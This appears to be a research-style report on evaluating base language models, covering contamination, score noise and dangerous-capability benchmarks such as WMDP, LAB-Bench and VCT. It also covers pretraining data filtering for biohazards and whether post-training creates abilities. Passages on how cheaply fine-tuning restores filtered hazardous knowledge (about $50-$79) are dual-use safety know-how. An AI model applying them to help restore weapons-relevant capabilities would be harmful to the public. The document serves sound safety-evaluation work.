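Evaluators can reduce these errors by using more than one format and by reading the model's output whenever a score looks implausible. This is especially important for dangerous abilities, because a formatting failure makes a model look safer than it is.

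### Test questions and test style in the training data

Test questions end up on the web, and a model trained on the web may have memorised some of the answers. Suppose a model would answer half the questions correctly without having seen them. If its training data contained 10% of the questions with their answers, and it remembers those perfectly, its score rises from 50% to 55%. Contamination can also mislead researchers about later training. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning worked as well with meaningless rewards as with correct ones, and attribute this to test material in the models' mid-training data.

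Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of text that also appear in a test. Vollmer, for example, searched for shared sequences of 13 units. This method finds copied questions but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Outsiders can check a fully open model like Olmo 3 because they have its training data. For most other models, they have to rely on the developer's search or write new questions and keep them private.

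Training data can also imitate a test without copying it. Ettinger and colleagues wanted data for the Olmo 3 mid-training mix that would raise scores on MATH. They had a model generate 100 new problems from each of a set of existing MATH problems, and added solutions written as short Python programs. They tested this data by further training a partly trained model on a mix of half web text and half new data. They repeated the experiment with other sources, including FineMath4+, a collection of mathematical web pages.

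The imitation problems raised the MATH score about 17 times as fast per token as FineMath4+ did. But they also lowered the MMLU score, which FineMath4+ left almost unchanged. Ettinger and colleagues call this "overcooking", meaning that specialisation had reduced general performance.

It is hard to tell how much of such a gain is real mathematical ability. The model was trained on mathematics, and some of what it learned should carry over to other problems. One way to check is to use a test that the developers did not target. On MATH, the base version of Olmo 3 32B scored 43.8 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 40.2. On DeepMind Math, which the Olmo team had held out, Olmo scored 29.6 and Llama scored 40.3. In coding, Olmo led on both HumanEval (65.8 to 57.4) and the held-out test, LBPP (21.8 to 11.8). The two models differ in many other ways, so these results don't prove that the targeted data caused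 the reversal in mathematics, but they do show that a lead on one mathematics test can disappear on another.

Held-out tests only work if developers don't use them to guide their work. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that other developers may have used its held-out tests this way, and encourages developers to say which tests they monitor.

### Random variation

Every test has a limited number of questions, so some of the difference between two scores is luck. For a score p on N questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/N). At a score of 50%, this is about 2.2 percentage points for a test with 500 questions and 0.4 points for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 points in its table as ties, a margin smaller than either of these standard errors. When two models answer the same questions, the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty in the gap between their scores, because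 they tend to get the same questions wrong.

Scores also fluctuate during training. One test in Vollmer's long-document training was to retrieve a planted item from each of 384 very long documents. The larger model found it in 68.8% of them after 12 billion tokens and in 66.9% after 18 billion, even though its loss on the same kind of document kept falling. The difference is seven documents, which could easily be due to chance.

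To find out which tests were too noisy to use, Ettinger and colleagues ran them on the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model, whose real ability should hardly have changed, and on ten other base models trained with a similar amount of computation. A test is informative if the differences between the ten models are large compared with the variation between the 50 checkpoints. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was too noisy because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no, so the team dropped it. They also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full tests where they could, generated more attempts per coding problem, and averaged the results within each group of tasks.

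### Scores near chance

Random guessing gets about 25% on a test with four options, but a model that scores 26% may still have learned a lot. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares two base models with about a billion parameters each, one trained on 400 billion tokens and the other, OLMo 2 1B, on 4 trillion. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, they got 48.6 and 67.5. On MMLU, scored by letter, they got 25.9 and 26.9, which alone would suggest that ten times as much training text had made almost no difference.

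Bits per byte can detect progress in weak models because the probability of a correct answer can rise long before the model would choose it. Ettinger and colleagues used it to compare training data. Their billion-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens, were too weak to show improvement on the main suite. But on correct solutions to mathematics problems, a model trained on the natural mix of sources scored 0.719 bits per byte and one trained on a mathematics-heavy mix scored 0.586 (lower is better). The team also checked that the ranking of small models on the easy suite agreed with their ranking on the main one.

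A base model that scores at chance on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge may still have some of that knowledge. Before treating such a score as reassuring, evaluators should at least try full-text scoring and check the probabilities of the correct answers.

### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons between base models are most reliable when one team tests all the models with the same software, prompts and settings. DeepSeek did this for V4.1-Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same approach for the previous generation. Independent teams can also get matching results if the original developers publish enough detail. *OPEN-1B* used a fixed version of the software based on Gu and colleagues' standard to test OLMo 2 1B, and reproduced the published MMLU score of 26.9 exactly.

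Identical settings are not always fair, though. Granite and Gemma 3 were tested the same way as their competitors, and the scores badly misrepresented them. Gu and colleagues test each model in two formats and keep the better result. This is a sensible compromise because it treats every model the same and limits the penalty for one that can't handle a particular format. Identical settings also can't correct for contamination or targeted training data, which is why held-out tests are worth running.

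Scores from successive checkpoints of one model are also comparable, provided the change is larger than the usual variation between checkpoints. Scores from separate reports are usually not comparable, even when the test name and number of worked examples match. Even a sound ranking of base models may change after tuning. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between base models' scores on knowledge tests and their tuned versions' performance on open-ended medical questions.

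The least reliable comparison is between a base model's score and a tuned model's score under a different prompt, as with Olmo 3's 52-point jump on MATH. A chat prompt can also lower a tuned model's score. *MobileMoE* (2026) reports MMLU-Pro results for 13 small tuned models, both with the test's original software, which uses no chat format, and with different software that does. Nine did worse with the chat format, and Gemma 3 1B scored 0.0.

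To separate these effects, evaluators can run the tuned model twice, once with the same prompt and output limit as the base model and once with its own chat format and a limit long enough for it to reason fully. The difference between the base score and the first tuned score is mostly due to post-training, and the difference between the two tuned scores is due to the prompt and the extra output.

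## Testing a base model for dangerous knowledge and skills

The methods for measuring general ability also work on hazardous subjects, but evaluators can't ask a model for a weapon and then check whether it works. Instead, they start from a threat model and ask specialists which obstacles stop most people from causing the harm. The Frontier Model Forum calls these obstacles bottlenecks. Laboratory skill is one example, because a novice who had read all the theory might still be unable to make a biological weapon. Evaluators then write harmless questions or tasks that call for knowledge or skill similar to what an attacker would need to get past the bottleneck. They can choose the wrong bottleneck, though. A model that can't come up with ideas for new biological threats might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

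### Knowledge and practical tasks

Testing a base model for knowledge is much easier than testing it for practical skill. In biology, evaluators can give it multiple-choice questions about viruses and laboratory methods, or measure its loss on research papers. Neither test shows whether the model could help a novice through weeks of laboratory work, when the advice has to fit whatever has just gone wrong. Similarly, a model can know a lot about toxic chemicals without being able to guide anyone through making one.

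Evaluators can test a base model's cyber skills by asking it questions about computer security or having it look for flaws in code in the prompt. Breaking into a server is a long task, so evaluators normally test it with a tuned model in a scaffold. Cyber results are harder to interpret than biology results because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks.

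To test for skill at automating AI research, evaluators can give a base model short programming problems that software checks. They need a tuned model for anything like a research project, such as the research engineering tasks on which RE-Bench compares models with human experts.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark might not be informative for an early-stage model before fine-tuning, so in practice, tests of a base model for dangerous capabilities mostly measure knowledge. This is useful for assessing the risk from biological weapons, where a lack of knowledge is one of the things that hold novices back. It is much less useful for cyberattacks and AI research, where the danger comes mainly from long tasks that a base model may fail and a tuned version may complete.

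### Three public tests

Developers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the questions to cover knowledge related to what an attacker would want, without the dangerous details. The biology questions cover topics including virology, the history of bioweapons and genetic techniques. WMDP tests factual knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that real misuse may also require a model to interpret images or use tools.

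Some of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, nearly twice as much as random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they scored 1,076 questions by the full text of each answer. Their own 6.9-billion-parameter model scored about 50% on the original test, 43% on the first stricter version and 36% on the second. WMDP can still show whether a small model lacks this knowledge, but it is probably so easy that the strongest current models would get similar scores.

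LAB-Bench tests practical biology research, including the use of laboratory protocols. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers' safety policies, reports that human experts scored 79% on the protocol questions and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1% when evaluators took its most common answer from 32 attempts. That model dates from 2024, so the leading models of 2026 have probably reached the experts' level, and these questions no longer do much to rank them. The test leaves out manual work. It also covers ordinary biology, so a good research assistant and a dangerous one could get the same score.

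The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It comes closer to testing the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, but it still measures advice, not whether a person could act on it. Many of its questions depend on images, so a text-only base model can't take the test as designed. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported VCT results in 2025, which suggests it was still useful for testing leading models then. Those models have improved a great deal since, so it may now distinguish between them less well.

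*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the three developers' reports. Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT score but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. None of the developers published example questions from their benchmarks, fully described their elicitation, or specified what result would have proved their conclusions wrong.

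### Comparing a new model with one already judged safe

In a relative capability assessment, a developer runs the same tests on a new model and on one it has already judged safe, so it doesn't have to decide what a score means in absolute terms. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous than the older one. The Frontier Model Forum also allows a developer to argue that a new model is about as capable as one that specific safeguards have made safe, and that it will be given similar safeguards.

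The Forum recommends tests that correlate with broader abilities and still separate strong models from weak ones. The set should include both general and specialised tests, since a jump in general knowledge may be an early sign of a change that a narrow test misses. A developer can save money by running part of each test first, then running the rest only if the first results are close to a level of concern.

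A new model often scores higher than an older one on some tests and lower on others. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash Base scored lower than V4-Pro Base in factual recall and mathematics but slightly higher in code, so even if V4-Pro had been safe, the comparison could not have ruled out that the newer model was more dangerous in cyber operations. When a new model is better at something, the Forum suggests considering how far it is from the danger threshold and how reliably the tests predict real-world ability. A small improvement may be acceptable far below the threshold but not near it. Many developers also decide in advance to run a fuller assessment once a model has improved by a certain amount or a certain time has passed.

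A new base model that scores below an older, tuned model may overtake it after its own tuning, so the lower score doesn't show that the new model is less dangerous. Comparing two base models is fairer, but the new one could still gain more from tuning. Contamination can also distort the comparison. If the older model had memorised some of the test answers, its score would be too high, and the new model would look safer than it is.

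A model can also have an unusual ability that the tests don't cover. The Forum's examples include computer use, extended reasoning and new kinds of input that could help with laboratory work. The Forum recommends asking specialists whether such an ability changes the threat, even if the model's general scores are well below those of frontier models.

Finally, the original verdict on the older model may be out of date, because people may have since found better ways to elicit its abilities. A lower score than the older model's would then prove little. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, or leaving some room for better elicitation techniques.

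### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR wrote its template for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A developer that adopts it treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a general capability threshold on every listed test of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a set of "pre-hazard thresholds" on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
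- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences.

METR leaves the thresholds blank for developers to fill in. The pre-hazard thresholds should be well below the scores of human experts and of the reference models, some of which appear in this table.

| Area | Example test | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | LAB-Bench protocol questions | Human experts 79%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
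| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | BioLP-Bench (laboratory protocols) | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul (finding flaws in real code) | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

If the model fails any condition, the developer must run more intensive tests. These may include trials with human participants and a serious effort to get the model to do tasks that a dangerous model could do. The developer repeats this process for any model trained with at least four times as much effective computation as the last one it evaluated. It also repeats the process every six months, because post-training techniques keep improving. Before any of this, it must forecast how much more training would take its models past the thresholds.

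The condition on biological data covers models that relative assessment could miss. A model trained only on protein sequences, for example, would do terribly on a general knowledge test but might still help someone design a pathogen. However, both of the template's example tests for weapons are about biology, so a developer that copied the list without adding to it would not measure chemical knowledge.

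The developer also has to take care when applying the thresholds to a base model. Suppose it sets the mathematics threshold at 76.6, GPT-4o's score on MATH in METR's list. Olmo 3 Base 32B would score far below that, but the same model scored far above it after imitation training. The developer would have to test the tuned version or set a much lower threshold for the base model. For tests of long tasks, METR similarly requires the developer to train the model to use tools and try several scaffolds before relying on a low score.

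### Removing hazardous text from the training data

A low score on any of these tests can mean either that the base model lacks the knowledge or that the test failed to elicit it. To investigate which, researchers can train two models in the same way, except that they remove hazardous text from one model's training data, and then compare the results.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They built a list of terms from scientific papers related to WMDP-Bio and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training set. In a more selective version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. Even the most compute-intensive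 combination of filters added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The table below shows the results for the base models, with no instruction tuning. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio. The last column is the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in pre-training | Filter in mid-training | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, full text | MMLU | General average |
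|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Selective | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Selective | Selective | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When O'Brien and colleagues scored the full text of each answer, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests. In another experiment, the team trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the models' WMDP-Bio scores often went up. The false documents can't have taught them the right answers, so the team suspects that the models had become familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the answer options.

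Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. They describe the models only as medium-sized. Filtering reduced the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, prose or code, but the mathematics results were noisy. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know the subject well.

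The study also shows that choosing a filter is hard. The method that best spotted harmful documents in a set of artificial examples used a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team added it as a second filtering stage on real training data, the resulting model's WMDP score went up slightly. Chen and colleagues think real documents may be too different from the artificial ones.

### How the effect changes with scale

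Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to test usefully, so Rathi and Radford instead removed medical text and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

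The researchers compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. For example, an article on water-efficient farming might contain a single phrase about disease. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can hide the phrase and keep the rest. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less.

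The effect of filtering grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Even after Rathi and Radford tuned their largest filtered models to answer multiple-choice questions, the models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models also did slightly worse in biology, but not in other subjects.

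Filtering also has a larger effect on larger protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They then measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

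These averages hide large differences between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, while the family that includes influenza accounted for almost none. A base-model measurement that reported only the average could mislead readers about how well the filter worked on a particular pathogen.

### Whether later tuning restores the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. The two methods initially gave broadly similar WMDP-Bio scores. The team then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models' scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that the circuit-broken models had kept the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned much of it, a difference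 that the initial scores did not show.

The filtered models also resisted tuning on the hazardous subject itself for up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand. In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the ability of their largest token-filtered model as they did after unlearning, another method of suppressing knowledge after pre-training. With document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as after unlearning.

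But the cost to an attacker is still low. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. Restoring their own largest protein model's lost ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79. This made the model slightly worse at other proteins, but that is unlikely to deter someone interested in viruses.

The best objection to these estimates is that an attacker also needs the right data. Creating WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This objection is stronger for unpublished laboratory know-how than for protein sequences, which anyone can download from public databases. Worst-case tuning experiments are needed to measure how much a determined attacker could add to an open model. Filtering shows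 at least that ordinary post-training won't bring out knowledge the base model never had, if the post-training data doesn't contain it.

### Information in the prompt

A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using it, so the team recommends combining filtering with circuit breaking. However, no combination they tested still worked when the team both tuned the model and supplied the text.

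The researchers argue that this may add little risk in some cases, because a person who can find the right paper can read it themselves. That seems reasonable when a single abstract answers the question. The argument is less reassuring for a more capable model that can search the web, combine many papers and explain them to a novice. A model with 6.9 billion parameters was too weak to test that case. A base measurement should therefore supply the relevant text with some questions, especially if the finished system will have a search tool.

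Evaluators also need to know what the developer filtered out, because two base models with equal general scores may differ greatly in what they know about pathogens. Developers rarely give details. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies avoid revealing how they prepare their data (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). According to the same article, OpenAI has said that it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the pre-training data of its open-weight model. Even a developer that tries to remove everything dangerous will miss some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filters make errors, that the web contains many languages, and that whether a text is harmful can depend on its context.

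## Does post-training create abilities or bring out existing ones?

A measurement of the base model can serve as an upper bound on the finished model's abilities only if post-training creates no new ones. Opinion on whether it does has shifted since 2023, partly because post-training has changed.

### Exam scores before and after preference training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains early evidence that post-training adds little to a model's abilities. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams on GPT-4's base model and on the version after preference training. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned version 74.0%. OpenAI took this to suggest that post-training did not substantially change the base model's capability.

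Scores on some individual exams changed more than the averages did. The tuned version did better than the base model on a chemistry competition (63.3% against 51.7%) and the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test (67.5% against 57.5%). It did worse on SAT mathematics (86.2% against 91.4%) and art history (66.2% against 72.5%). These exams are short, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

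Multiple-choice exams also suit a base model better than written ones. OpenAI noted that it could not easily compare the two versions on free-response questions, because its method of collecting answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests written analysis of literature and language, with human graders marking answers from 0 to 2. The base versions of Ministral 3 14B and DeepSeek V3 answered every question but earned only 2.5% and 2.7% of the available marks, far less than their tuned versions. The prompts and output limits differed between base and tuned models, so the gap does not measure how much ability tuning added.

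The 2023 comparison is also out of date because it covered only preference training, and developers now add long periods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### When base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that this newer training also creates little new ability, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions usually did better with one attempt, but the gap closed as the number of attempts grew, and at large k the base models matched or overtook them.

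Suppose, for example, that a base model solves 90 out of 100 problems, each on 10% of its attempts, and never solves the other 10. Training raises its success rate to 70% on 80 of those 90 problems but lowers it to zero on the remaining 10. The average score with one attempt per problem rises from 9% to 56%. But with several hundred attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 90 problems and the trained model only 80.

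Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. They also checked how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already produce them. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, could extend what the model was able to solve.

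*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports the same narrowing. When its models went through imitation training and then reinforcement learning on mathematics, pass@1 kept improving while pass@32 fell. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from mathematics problems that a model solves in a single response, without tools. If the pattern held for all tasks, evaluators could use a base model's pass@k at large k as an approximate ceiling for any model post-trained from it without a stronger teacher.

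### Searches that depend on each other

Some tasks require a model to act, look at the result and decide what to do next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may have to search for the film, then search for the director by name. More attempts may not help if each allows only one search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can include up to T rounds of tool use. When T is zero, this is ordinary pass@k.

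The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. They trained one to imitate 200 expert examples of searching for an answer. They trained the other on the same 200 problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. The search tool returned one paragraph at a time from a set of ten, two of which were relevant.

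The test had 100 mathematics problems to be solved without a tool, 100 questions that needed two independent searches, and 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. The table below shows how many problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available.

| Type of problem | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
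|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On dependent searches, the starting model scored 36.3% with a single attempt, slightly better than the 33.5% it scored after reinforcement learning. The trained version overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64 attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

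The counts are too small to settle the question. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed problems would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The mathematics row also suggests how much the counts can change for unrelated reasons. Neither version had trained on mathematics, yet the imitation version solved five more problems than the starting model, a larger net change than the gain of four on dependent searches credited to reinforcement learning. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end of reinforcement learning solved 78 of the dependent searches, only one more than the starting model.

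The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is more convincing. Nine dependent searches were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, a split that chance would rarely produce. The model trained by imitation also tried far fewer different sequences of searches, about 15 per problem over 64 attempts, compared with about 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

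Zhai and colleagues examined the five dependent-search problems that the model solved only after training. The starting model had usually found the right first paragraph but failed to turn it into a useful second search. The trained model's search queries were fairly probable under the starting model, but its reasoning about the results was less probable. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as reweighting, meaning that training made some of the model's existing strategies more likely. This is in tension with their claim that the agent learned something new, because the starting model might have used those strategies if given more than 64 attempts.

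The starting model had also already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment cannot show what post-training as a whole adds to a base model. The tool made a much larger difference than the training. Without the tool, the starting model solved only 3 of the 100 dependent searches in 64 attempts.

### A larger search agent

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes a similar experiment with a stronger starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, which could already work as a search agent. Databricks trained one version to write reports from biomedical abstracts. The team scored each report by how many of the expected points it covered, and recorded the best score out of k attempts.

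The best score among 16 attempts rose after every round of training, as did the best score at every smaller number of attempts. If training had only made the model's best reports more frequent, the best of 16 should have stayed about the same. After three rounds, the trained model did as well with one attempt as the starting model did with eight, and its best of two beat the starting model's best of 16. This improvement at every number of attempts is better evidence that training expanded the model's abilities than a handful of newly solved problems would be. It doesn't quite show that the trained model solved problems the starting model could not, since a better report may only cover a few more points.

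A second version was trained on questions that ask for one person or thing matching several clues. The team had the model attempt each question 16 times both before and after training. After training, it solved at least once 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had never solved, even though the team had left them out of the training. Of the questions that the starting model had always solved, the trained model failed at least once on 6.4%, but it still solved each of them at least once.

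### Unsolved does not mean impossible

A model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success. If it solves a problem 0.1% of the time, the probability that 256 independent attempts all fail is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The same calculation shows that a short run of failures rules out little. The table gives the highest success rate at which a model would still have a 5% chance of failing every attempt.

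| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |

Some of the newly solved questions in *KARL* could have been solved by luck. Suppose the starting model could solve a question 3% of the time. It would fail all 16 attempts about 61% of the time, and the question would then count as unsolved. Without further training, the same model would have about a 39% chance of solving it at least once in another 16 attempts. Running two sets of 16 attempts with the starting model would show how many questions switch between solved and unsolved by chance. This kind of luck cannot explain why the trained agent's best scores rose at every number of attempts.

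The difference between a very rare ability and an absent one matters for base testing, because a large enough test could find the rare one. It matters less to someone trying to misuse the model. An exploit that works once in a thousand attempts is useful only to someone who can make thousands of attempts. If post-training raises the success rate to 50%, almost anyone can use it. Post-training can therefore make a model much more dangerous without creating a new ability, and a base test with only a few attempts would probably miss the rare ability.

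### Learning from problems that always fail

Reinforcement learning has an obvious difficulty with problems the model never solves. The usual method makes a group of attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Developers add a tiny constant to the divisor so that it is never zero. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. With a success rate of 0.1%, all eight attempts would fail in more than 99% of groups.

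Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a small amount of outside help. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They chose 20 problems near the limits of what it could solve, had a teacher model write structured solutions, and trained the model to imitate them. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

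They tested five models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The table gives pass@256 averaged over the three tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
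| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. That 0.5-point average decline includes a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a loss of 15 for Llama, so someone who tested only one of these models could have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion about what reinforcement learning does.

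The curriculum results are consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher can add new abilities, but they do not show that reinforcement learning alone would have done so.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model had already been trained in long reasoning, but it scored 15.2 on MATH500 and 0.0 on the 2024 AIME with one attempt. The output limit or the prompt may have kept it from showing what it could do. If so, part of the gain would come from learning to finish its answers in the required form.

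Guessing is another problem when a test allows 256 attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 256 random guesses would include the correct answer for about 23% of the problems. Three of the five starting models did worse than that on the 2025 exam. A correct answer among hundreds of attempts is weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks the working. Cai and colleagues mention other research in which reinforcement learning looks better when the reasoning is evaluated as well as the answer.

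### How training changed the moves in chess

Researchers can measure the changes directly in chess, because a position has a limited number of legal moves and they can calculate the model's probability for each one. Shen and colleagues compared these probabilities before and after reinforcement learning on puzzles. The model they started with had already learned to imitate lines of analysis, so this study also compares against a partly tuned model.

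They first tested whether training had only sharpened the model's move probabilities. Sharpening means raising every probability to the same power, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, squaring and rescaling turns them into about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move becomes more likely, but the order never changes, so sharpening cannot turn an unlikely move into the most likely one. The models became sharper on average, but a single power described the changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied a lot between positions.

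Shen and colleagues sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, training more often raised the correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often made a wrong favourite more likely while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This mixture helps explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models and sometimes fell.

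A model that gives a move a 4% probability would play it at least once in 64 attempts about 93% of the time. But puzzles often need several correct moves in a row. If three moves each had an independent 4% probability, the model would play all three about once in 15,600 attempts. If training raised each probability to 50%, it would play all three once in eight attempts. Making each move more likely can therefore turn a puzzle the model almost never solves into one it solves fairly often. The original puzzle would almost never have produced a reward during training, so the improvement would have to come from training on other puzzles.

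In their written analysis, the models considered more alternatives and better moves, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines longer than five moves. Shen and colleagues also describe two other replies to Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning combines skills from pre-training into new ones, and Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failures on others.

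### Four regimes from elicitation to creation

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense a base model can already write almost anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest asking what a model can produce in practice with limited attempts and limited training. They call this its accessible support. They describe training as elicitation when it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and as creation when it makes new behaviour accessible.

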